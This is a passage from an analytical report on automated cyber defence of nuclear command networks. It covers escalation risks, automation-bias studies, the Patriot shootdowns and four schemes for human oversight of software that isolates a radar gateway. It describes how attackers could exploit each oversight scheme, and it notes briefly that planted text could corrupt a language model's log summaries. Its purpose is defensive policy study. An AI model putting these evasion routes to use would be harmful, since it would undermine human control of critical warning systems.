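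It was easier to stay calm because there was no crisis at the time, staff could visit the silos, and the loss affected control of some missiles but not attack warning. The case shows that trained crews can treat a large and puzzling loss of contact as a fault. It is weak evidence of how crews would respond during a confrontation between nuclear-armed states, when 45 minutes would be longer than the entire warning time for an intercontinental attack.

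### Damage to a shared system

An automated response could also cause trouble abroad if it damaged something that both nuclear and conventional forces used. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) explains why such entanglement is dangerous even when people choose the targets. In a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would have reason to attack the other's satellites, radars and communications to gain an advantage in the conventional fighting. If nuclear forces relied on the same equipment, the attack would weaken them too. Acton calls this an "incidental attack".

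American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attacks but also alert defences against non-nuclear missiles, as War on the Rocks explains. An enemy might disable one just to get its conventional missiles through, and Washington might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike. The United States could respond dangerously even if it didn't fear being disarmed, because its 2018 nuclear policy threatened a possible nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems. Acton considers that threat disproportionate and thinks adversaries might dismiss it as bluster.

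He gives four reasons for thinking that the risk is growing:

1. Non-nuclear weapons, including cyber weapons, are getting better at attacking command and warning systems.
2. The United States relies increasingly on equipment that serves both kinds of forces, and China and Russia probably do too.
3. Cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American system with fewer backups.
4. All three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on this equipment.

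New weapons can also entangle previously separate systems. Acton's example is a non-nuclear hypersonic glider, which early-warning satellites would probably detect better than radar. If the United States deployed such gliders, Russia's early-warning satellites would gain a role in conventional war, and the United States would have a new reason to attack those satellites.

In his 2020 article, Acton describes three further mistakes specific to cyber operations, and an autonomous defender could make each more likely. One is mistaking spying for an attack. If the defender followed an intruder back to a foreign military server to collect evidence, the server's owners would see a break-in. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that network operators often can't tell spying from preparation for an attack, and that a state expecting an attack might use force first.

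Malicious code can also spread further than its creators intended. A counterattack on a conventional network might reach a nuclear one, particularly if they share equipment. Finally, the victim may blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. A White House official later said that the government had assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers were in fact teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. The case is evidence of misattribution under pressure, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

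There is good evidence that nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, at least in the United States, but the claim that an attack on this equipment would lead to nuclear use is conjecture. Kroenig and Massa's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* disputes it, calling "use it or lose it" false logic and noting that states have often used dual-capable systems without inadvertent nuclear escalation. A leader who strikes first must also face the opponent's remaining weapons, which is a strong reason to wait. However, the historical record covers the use of dual-capable systems in war, so it is a weaker guide to what would happen if a state lost one that warns of nuclear attack.

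### False data and the shape of the network

Schneider thinks that researchers disagree about entanglement and other cyber risks partly because they overlook how states build their networks. A network consists of nodes, such as radars and command posts, and the links between them. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one or two hubs may disable it. The internet, with many small nodes and many paths between them, can lose a great many nodes at random and keep working. Schneider combines this difference with entanglement to predict which risk will be greatest:

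| | A few large hubs with few paths | Many small nodes with many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional forces share the network | Inadvertent use | Accidental use |
| Nuclear forces have a separate network | Deliberate use | Most resistant to cyber attack, but least efficient and most expensive |

If every order passes through one hub that serves only nuclear forces, an attacker knows exactly what it is attacking and may believe that disabling the hub would prevent retaliation. That belief makes a deliberate nuclear first strike more tempting. If conventional forces use the hub too, it becomes a target in a conventional war, and an attacker may damage nuclear command without meaning to.

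Many small shared nodes reduce both of these risks, because no single node is worth much as a target. But such a network can become so complicated that its operators can't predict the effects of an attack or a fault, which makes an accident more likely.

Real systems combine these designs. According to Schneider, modern warning sensors are numerous and varied, so losing one does little harm, but they send their data to a few large processing centres. Command posts are also few, partly because states want to prevent unauthorised launches. Schneider regards these posts as the most dangerous targets for a cyber attack but also the hardest to reach.

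She nevertheless ranks attacks on trust in data above attacks that disable a command post or a processing centre, because they are more likely to succeed. Cutting the power to a processing centre would probably disable it only briefly, since it should have generators. Breaking into its encrypted radio, satellite or cable links would be very difficult. An attacker who plants false data only has to confuse people, and new techniques for injecting malicious code by radio may make access easier. The centres also sort their data with algorithms that operators may not fully understand.

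Schneider then argues that operators who find some false readings don't know which others to doubt, so they stop trusting the whole system. In this account, leaders who fear that they can't rely on their warnings or communications put their forces on alert and delegate authority to launch. With forces in that state, even a minor cyber attack could lead to accidental nuclear use.

The early steps are plausible, and experiments on deceiving software support the claim that false data can get through. The wargame gives some support for the step from vulnerability to delegation. But nobody has measured how often distrust of data leads to a nuclear alert, or how often an alert leads to accidental use. Schneider acknowledges that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspected a cyber weakness. Distrust might even prevent a war if leaders refused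 to act on a warning they doubted.

An autonomous defender could damage trust even if no enemy planted any data. If the software wrongly isolated the gateway several times, staff might doubt the reports that came through after they reconnected it. The software can also undo the benefit of having many paths. If one program could isolate the gateways at all twelve radar sites, it would be a hub, even though the radars were spread out.

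### The sceptics' evidence

Schneider cites studies of large sets of cases, conventional wars, wargames and surveys, none of which found that cyber operations make crises more violent. Researchers have suggested that this is because their physical effects are often temporary and because people react less emotionally to hacking than to more visible force. Uncertainty can also encourage restraint, as it did among the players who doubted their own nuclear command.

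The Cato Institute, an American think tank, also finds that past cyber operations have not led to escalation, but warns that a more aggressive American policy could change this. Lindsay stresses in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that gaining covert control of NC3 remotely would be hard, but still sees a risk of confusion and miscalculation in a nuclear crisis.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) is more pessimistic. It describes two decades of growing aggression, including physical destruction in Iran, power cuts in Ukraine and the worldwide damage from Russia's NotPetya attack. These cases show that cyber attacks have become more harmful, but not that they lead to war.

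The past cyberattacks that sceptics cite are good evidence that hacking a company or a power grid will not usually start a war. They are weaker evidence about NC3, because researchers have no public collection of attacks on nuclear command to study. Those attackers also chose how far to go, which nobody does when a defence fails. A network failure still looks unlikely to lead directly to nuclear use. It would be more dangerous if a war had already begun, forces were on alert and leaders had only minutes to decide.

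### Reducing the need for fast defence

If losing the gateway did less harm, the software would not need to respond in seconds. One way to reduce the harm is to give nuclear forces their own sensors and links. An attack on conventional forces would then be less likely to affect nuclear ones, and a satellite company's automated defence could not cut a nuclear link. Separate systems would be expensive, and nuclear forces would lose the extra data and capacity that shared systems provide.

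A separate network with only a few hubs would also be the design Schneider considers most likely to encourage a deliberate first strike. To avoid this, a state would have to build many separate paths, which is the most expensive of her options. Even then, the separation might be incomplete. Acton notes that physically isolating a network does not guarantee its security. He also notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, and the two networks may meet at these systems.

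A simpler network gives defenders less to watch and makes faults easier to diagnose. At the radar site, staff could deliver software updates by hand so that the gateway needed to contact other computers less often. But the updates would arrive later, leaving known flaws open for longer. Removing duplicate equipment would also simplify the network, but it would leave fewer paths for the radar reports.

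Manual fallbacks let people keep working while they investigate a suspected attack. They could include a voice line for radar reports or printed procedures for checking an order. Manual work is slower, carries less information and takes practice.

A backup for sending messages should not give more people the authority to launch. Acton warns that fear of hacking could lead a state to delegate launch authority to many junior officers who can give orders without electronic communications. A state might also remove the electronic locks on its weapons in case hackers used them to block a proper order. Both measures would make it more likely that a proper launch order could be carried out, but would also raise the risk of unauthorised use.

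A crisis communication link would let one government tell another that its own software had cut a shared satellite connection. The other government might not believe the explanation, and offering it would reveal a weakness during a crisis. The link would also need protection against hackers.

Governments could use such links to agree on rules beforehand. Acton proposes that states assure each other that only a head of state or government can approve a cyber operation against another state's nuclear systems, including shared ones. Software that could hack back by itself would be hard to reconcile with that promise. A more ambitious agreement would ban these operations, but each state would lose intelligence it now collects, and inspectors could not verify compliance in the usual way. Acton still thinks such agreements can work. In 2015, the American and Chinese presidents agreed not to steal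 business secrets by hacking, and in 2018 an American intelligence centre reported less Chinese cyber activity than before the agreement.

Giving leaders more time to decide would probably reduce the pressure for fast defence more than any of these measures. Acton argues that the risk of escalation would fall if the United States or Russia relied less on plans to launch their weapons before an incoming attack lands. If leaders planned to wait, a 45-minute loss of radar reports would be less likely to force a decision.

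If leaders wait to launch, an attack might destroy some weapons and command posts before they can be used. The state would need enough of its submarines or mobile missiles to survive, and communications that could still reach them. States that aren't confident of having both may prefer to launch sooner. In 2019, Acton thought that China was considering a policy of launching under attack, probably only during crises. Such a policy would give its leaders less time to find out whether an attack or a mistake by their own software had caused a radar report to go missing.

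## Whether people can supervise defence that acts in seconds

Nearly every safeguard described so far relies on a person to approve, veto or undo an isolation. That person has to notice when the software is wrong before the error causes harm. Experiments suggest that people often fail to notice, even without a deadline.

### Following a machine that is wrong

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with more than 550 participants. Each participant briefly saw a series of aerial images marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say which it was and whether to fire a missile. An AI gave an opinion, which was in fact random, and the participant could change the answer. When the AI disagreed, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy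 fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

Professionals are better at resisting bad advice, but they don't do it reliably. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20 percent correctly and the most experienced about 45 percent.

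Knowing a little about AI may not help people supervise it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew slightly more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the best informed. A short training course could therefore leave operators more trusting of AI than before.

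In an older experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always right. Students without an automated aid responded to 97 percent of the events that mattered, but students with one responded to only 59 percent of the events it failed to point out. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. The equivalent mistakes at the gateway would be overlooking an intruder because the software had raised no alarm, and approving an isolation that the radar site's own records showed to be unnecessary.

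None of these experiments involved network operators, and there seems to be no published test of people deciding whether to isolate a link like the gateway. Supervision could still help, since an operator who rejected 45 percent of the software's wrong isolations would nearly halve their number, if there was time to check each one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that deference can turn a human in the loop into a human on the loop. An operator who deferred in this way would still have to approve every isolation, but would in practice no longer be deciding whether to isolate the link.

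### The Patriot shootings

The American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait fired on a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's friendly identification signal was not working. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could not easily check their screen against anyone else's. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

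On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. A person was supervising the system but misunderstood what it would do without another order.

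The US Defense Science Board later pointed out that there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine Iraqi missile attacks. Almost everything that flew past a Patriot crew was friendly, but the crews had trained mainly for attacks. Operators at the gateway would similarly see far more false alarms than real ones.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on autonomous weapons by the advocacy group ARI, argues that human-on-the-loop oversight fails under realistic conditions because of automation bias and short decision times. The Tornado case fits this description well. But the crew also lacked the right training and a working link to other units, and the army could have supplied both even though the time to decide was short.

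### Three warnings that people rejected

People have also overruled machines when much more was at stake. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had reached the live displays. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the warning sensors, which showed no launches.

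On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip put false numbers into the count of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. But the count kept changing and differed between command posts, and the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov had less evidence. Soviet ground radars could not have confirmed an attack until several minutes later, and he reported a false alarm before then. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it.

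Three things helped these officers. They could spend a few minutes checking because an intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive. The Americans also had independent sensors whose data did not depend on the faulty computer. Finally, the officers were allowed to doubt the warnings. NORAD officers routinely discussed whether a warning was real before anyone acted on it, and Petrov's job was to judge the warning, not just to pass it on. His superiors still reprimanded him afterwards, officially for an incomplete logbook. The crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute, no second source they could easily consult and training that discouraged doubt.

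These successes are poor evidence that an operator would correctly overrule a network defender. People would hesitate to help start a nuclear war because of one computer's warning, whereas isolating a gateway looks like routine maintenance. Officers in 1979, 1980 and 1983 could also prevent a disaster by not escalating a warning they doubted, but if software isolates the gateway unless somebody objects, an operator who doubts the decision has to object within seconds.

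### Four ways to involve a person

The earlier gateway example gave the operator five minutes. In this version, the intruder is faster and the operator has had more practice. The intruder will reach the command centre 30 seconds after the alarm, and the operator needs three minutes to judge whether the alarm is real. Cutting or restoring the connections takes ten seconds, and the backup line is off. The table compares four arrangements, assuming the operator judges correctly.

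| Arrangement | Gateway isolated after | Is a real intruder stopped in time? | Radar reports lost to a false alarm | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 3 min 10 s | No | None | The gateway stays connected |
| Veto within 15 seconds | 25 s | Yes | 2 min 45 s | The gateway stays isolated |
| Authorisation in advance | 10 s | Yes | 3 min | The gateway stays isolated |
| Containment that lapses after four minutes | 10 s | Yes, but only for four minutes | 3 min | The gateway reconnects |

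None of these arrangements lets a person judge the alarm in time to stop the intruder. The choice is when the person should spend three minutes judging it, and what should happen without that judgement.

Requiring **prior approval** protects the radar reports from a faked cyber attack, because the software can't cut them off by itself. But a real intruder reaches the command centre after 30 seconds, and the operator's approval comes two and a half minutes later. An attacker who wants to stay connected only has to keep the operator from answering, perhaps by striking at a shift change or raising other alarms first. Managers who see approvals arriving too late might press the operator to answer within ten seconds. Approval would then come before the intruder reached the command centre, but the operator would be approving alarms without checking them.

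With a **veto window**, the software announces that it will isolate the gateway in 15 seconds unless the operator objects. The operator's check takes three minutes, so silence is not evidence that the alarm is real. An attacker can therefore fake an intrusion to make the software cut off the radar, then distract the operator to prolong the loss. Lengthening the window to three minutes would allow the check but, like prior approval, would let a real intruder through.

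A short veto works better if the operator has an easier question to answer. A person can probably tell within 15 seconds whether a missile alert is in force or a technician is working on the gateway, because those facts can be on a display before the alarm sounds. The operator would then supply knowledge that the software lacks, without repeating its analysis of the traffic. An operator who vetoes every action would avoid blame for cutting off the radar, but would also disable the defence.

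**Authorisation in advance** lets the commander spend those three minutes, or three weeks, on the decision before any alarm. For example, the commander might authorise the software to isolate the gateway if two separate sensors report it contacting an address on a list of known hostile servers. When an alarm meets those conditions, the software acts at once. The commander can judge carefully how much the radar matters, but can't foresee everything about the night of the alarm. The attacker's best approach is to find out the conditions and meet them deliberately, or to wait until they are out of date.

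For that reason the authorisation needs its own expiry date. If it lapsed at the end of each shift unless the next commander renewed it, somebody would have to think about it at least daily. But renewal could easily become a habit. The site would also need to know whether a forgotten renewal left it with prior approval or no response at all.

When actions are authorised in advance, the phrase "human in the loop" can also guarantee little. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), American weapons policy counts some "fire and forget" missiles as human-in-the-loop systems because a person selects the target before the missile guides itself. An official could describe a pre-authorised isolation the same way, even though a person had approved it only for a type of event, weeks earlier.

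**Containment that lapses.** The software isolates the gateway immediately, and a timer reconnects it unless the operator confirms the isolation. The timer has to run for longer than the operator's check, or the intruder will be back before the answer. Checks vary in length, so suppose that the operator takes three minutes on average and is equally likely to finish in any remaining second, however long the check has already taken. If the timer runs for T minutes, the chance that it expires before the operator answers is

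$$P(\text{lapse}) = e^{-T/3}$$

and the average interruption from a false alarm is

$$3\,(1 - e^{-T/3}) \text{ minutes}$$

With a four-minute timer, a real intruder gets back in 26 percent of the time, and a false alarm interrupts the radar reports for 2.2 minutes on average. With a ten-minute timer, the figures are 4 percent and 2.9 minutes. The longer timer therefore adds only 0.7 minutes to the average interruption while someone is at the desk, but it adds six minutes if nobody is there.

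An attacker can exploit the lapse by keeping the operator busy until the timer runs out and then continuing the intrusion. They can also fake a new attack each time the gateway reconnects, which is why the limit on total blocking time discussed earlier is necessary. Engineers could reduce the first danger by having the timer restore only radar reports in a fixed format. An intruder on the gateway could still forge a report, but would find it harder to break into the command centre's computers.

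If the backup line is already carrying the reports, containment that lapses is probably the best of the four arrangements, because false alarms and unanswered alarms both do limited harm. A real intruder may return when containment lapses, but people will have had several minutes to respond. If the backup is off, the site has to choose between losing warning data and letting an intruder in, and a commander should make that choice in advance. Requiring prior approval by default protects the radar reports, but the commander should know that it won't stop a 30-second attack. Nobody seems to have compared these arrangements in tests with real operators and an attacker who knows the rules.

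### What the operator needs

The software should report any isolation to both the network operator and the officers waiting for radar data, over a line that does not pass through the gateway. The report needs authentication because an attacker could otherwise cut the link and send a message saying that the software had done it as a precaution. That might persuade the officers to wait while a real attack began. The operator also needs a second source of evidence, as the officers in 1979 and 1980 had. A telephone call to the radar site can provide this if the telephone doesn't share the same equipment.

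Operators have to be able to read logs in seconds. The first line could show what the software did, which evidence triggered it, when the action will expire and how to undo it, with the original records one click away. A language model could write a more detailed explanation, but it might produce a convincing justification for a wrong action, and an attacker can plant text that corrupts its summary. The operator should be able to check the main facts without relying on the model.

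Operators need practice because automation takes away the routine work through which people learn. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how the operator of an automated plant has little to do on most days but must take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is the hardest part of the job. Regular drills with the automatic defence switched off would maintain staff's skill in running the gateway by hand. Staff on a live warning network would have to hold these drills on a copy, or while another site covered for them.

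Other drills should leave the software on but have it give wrong recommendations. If the software is normally right 99 times out of 100, an operator who approves everything will also be right 99 times out of 100, but will never stop a mistake. Trainers could insert false recommendations without warning and count how many the operators reject. To be 95 percent confident that operators would catch at least nine in ten mistakes of a particular kind, trainers would need to see them catch 29 in a row. Such a test is practical, unlike the thousands of trials needed to show that the software almost never fails. But operators might learn to recognise drills, and an adversary might use tricks unlike the trainers'.

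Operators also need to know that nobody will punish them for a reasonable doubt. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding people accountable only for speed would probably lead to more of these errors, as it may have done with the Patriot.

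The US Army's cyber command is already working out how closely to supervise its AI agents. Its commander said in October 2026 that, for the time being, all the agents' work had a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Staff check the work daily, retrain the agents when necessary and give them more autonomy as they prove reliable. Project Griffin, a separate Army programme to develop agents that detect malicious activity and respond by themselves, attracted more than 100 proposals.

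Expanding autonomy step by step is a sensible way to handle ordinary mistakes, which will show up in daily checks. It protects less well against an adversary who lets the agents build up a good record and triggers a mistake later. The account does not connect these agents with nuclear networks, where daily checks would be too slow for a missile warning.

### Rules about human control

Most public commitments to human control concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. Whether they also restrict a network defender depends on their wording.

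The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, has two relevant parts. In the first, Congress gives its opinion that AI could strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks, but that people must take particular care not to make critical strategic assets easier to compromise. This applies quite directly to network defence, but as a "sense of Congress" it imposes no duty.

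The second part states that American policy is not to let AI compromise nuclear safeguards. It names three of them: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and positive human action in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The validation safeguard could cover some network defences, because software that blocked a real launch order as a forgery, or accepted a forged one, would interfere with validation. Isolating the radar gateway doesn't clearly fall under any of the three, and the policy doesn't require a person to approve any particular response.

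Commanders have made broader promises. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI must never make the command's decisions and that a human decision must stay in the loop. In written testimony to Congress in March 2025, he said that AI would speed up human decisions but remain subordinate to human authority and accountability. All four arrangements at the gateway could meet that standard, since a commander can be accountable for software that acts without human approval. In conference remarks that Trevithick reported in 2025, the officers accepted people "in or at least on the loop" for nuclear matters, which allows either approval or veto.

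The understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 covers only the use of nuclear weapons and is not legally binding. Shanahan finds it encouraging but thinks it distracts from a harder problem, that AI across nuclear command and connected systems could give leaders false confidence in their information. An automated defender that silently drops one radar's reports could create that false confidence without taking part in a launch decision.

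The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force and sets out a review process for autonomous weapons, but it does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The exclusion covers defensive software and, apparently, automatic hack-back, the response with the strongest case for a ban. Other rules, some of them secret, govern military cyber operations, so hack-back may still be prohibited.

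### A rule that came closer

The Biden administration's 2024 framework for AI in national security had more relevant wording. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* reports that the framework banned agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Radar reports inform such a decision. The ban could therefore have been read as stopping software from cutting off a critical warning link without a person's approval, though one radar among many might not have counted as critical. The framework allowed no waivers for prohibited uses.

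That ban no longer seems to be in force. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* rescinded the memorandum behind the framework, along with "associated guidance". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* confirms that the Biden administration had published the framework with that memorandum. The new memorandum requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor it and take corrective action. A veto or a lapsing block could meet this definition, because the definition does not require people to approve actions beforehand.

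The White House also ordered the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year and to update it within 90 days, a deadline that would have fallen in early September. There seems to be no public sign of the new version. Officials had the same 90 days to write a policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex. Either could contain detailed rules for defending nuclear networks, and outsiders might never see them.

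*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027, which would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For autonomous weapons and military AI more generally, the draft would require supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of failures and near misses, and study whether using AI makes people lose essential skills.

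Several of these requirements would suit the gateway, particularly the manual control and the record of near misses. But the draft is mainly about the use of force, and a program that disconnects a computer inside its own network doesn't select a target in the usual sense. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work against adaptive adversaries, while the administration proposes cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-November 2026 the two chambers still had to agree on a final act, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain.

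The clearest approval requirement for defensive work covers patches. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026, Pentagon developers have needed human review and approval for AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. That rule would cover an agent that writes a repair for the gateway's software, but probably not one that cuts the gateway off with an existing command, even though cutting it off could do more immediate harm than a bad patch. The difference is understandable in guidance for software developers, but it leaves the faster action with less oversight.

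### Reviewing the whole arrangement

A fail-safe review might find problems that these separate rules miss. Such a review periodically and independently examines nuclear and related systems for ways they could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States held one in the early 1990s under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022.

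In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for a new generation of fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state that take AI into account. She argues that keeping a human in the loop isn't enough if that person depends on AI-generated assessments or has too little time to question them. AI is also entering nuclear work through cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, not just through launch systems. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central and that engineers can test technology adequately. Williams thinks all three assumptions may no longer hold.

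At the radar site, such a review could cover things that no single office is responsible for. Reviewers could call the operator at three in the morning and see what the software does if nobody answers. They could trace what depends on the gateway, including anything the satellite company owns, and check whether the warning officers would learn of an isolation in time.

The reviews would be hard to staff, because reviewers need enough independence to criticise the system and enough access to understand it, and few people outside the military have that access. Williams notes that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review is also out of date as soon as the software changes. If reviews took place every five years and the defender was updated monthly, there would be 60 versions between reviews.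 A government could reduce this problem by requiring a smaller review whenever the software gains permission to take a new action by itself. A secret review might make a state's own network safer without reassuring its rivals, who would have little way of knowing whether it had been thorough.

The Federation of American Scientists published a policy fellow's proposal for a risk framework that would test particular AI systems more closely. The Pentagon and the agency that looks after American warheads would write common guidance on three risks: AI that confidently invents information, people who rely on AI too much, and attackers who exploit it. The most useful part for the gateway is the testing of operators, who would use the real system in conditions close to actual use, including when tired, distracted or under pressure.

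Such tests could supply the missing evidence on whether an operator can overrule a network defender. But the proposal focuses on early warning and decision support, and most of the concerns it raises are about generative AI, so somebody would have to extend it to fixed rules and learning agents that isolate machines. Its simulated attacks would use only known methods. Strategic Command would also help assess systems that it operates. An independent fail-safe review could check that work and use the results on tired operators to decide whether a 15-second veto is a real safeguard.
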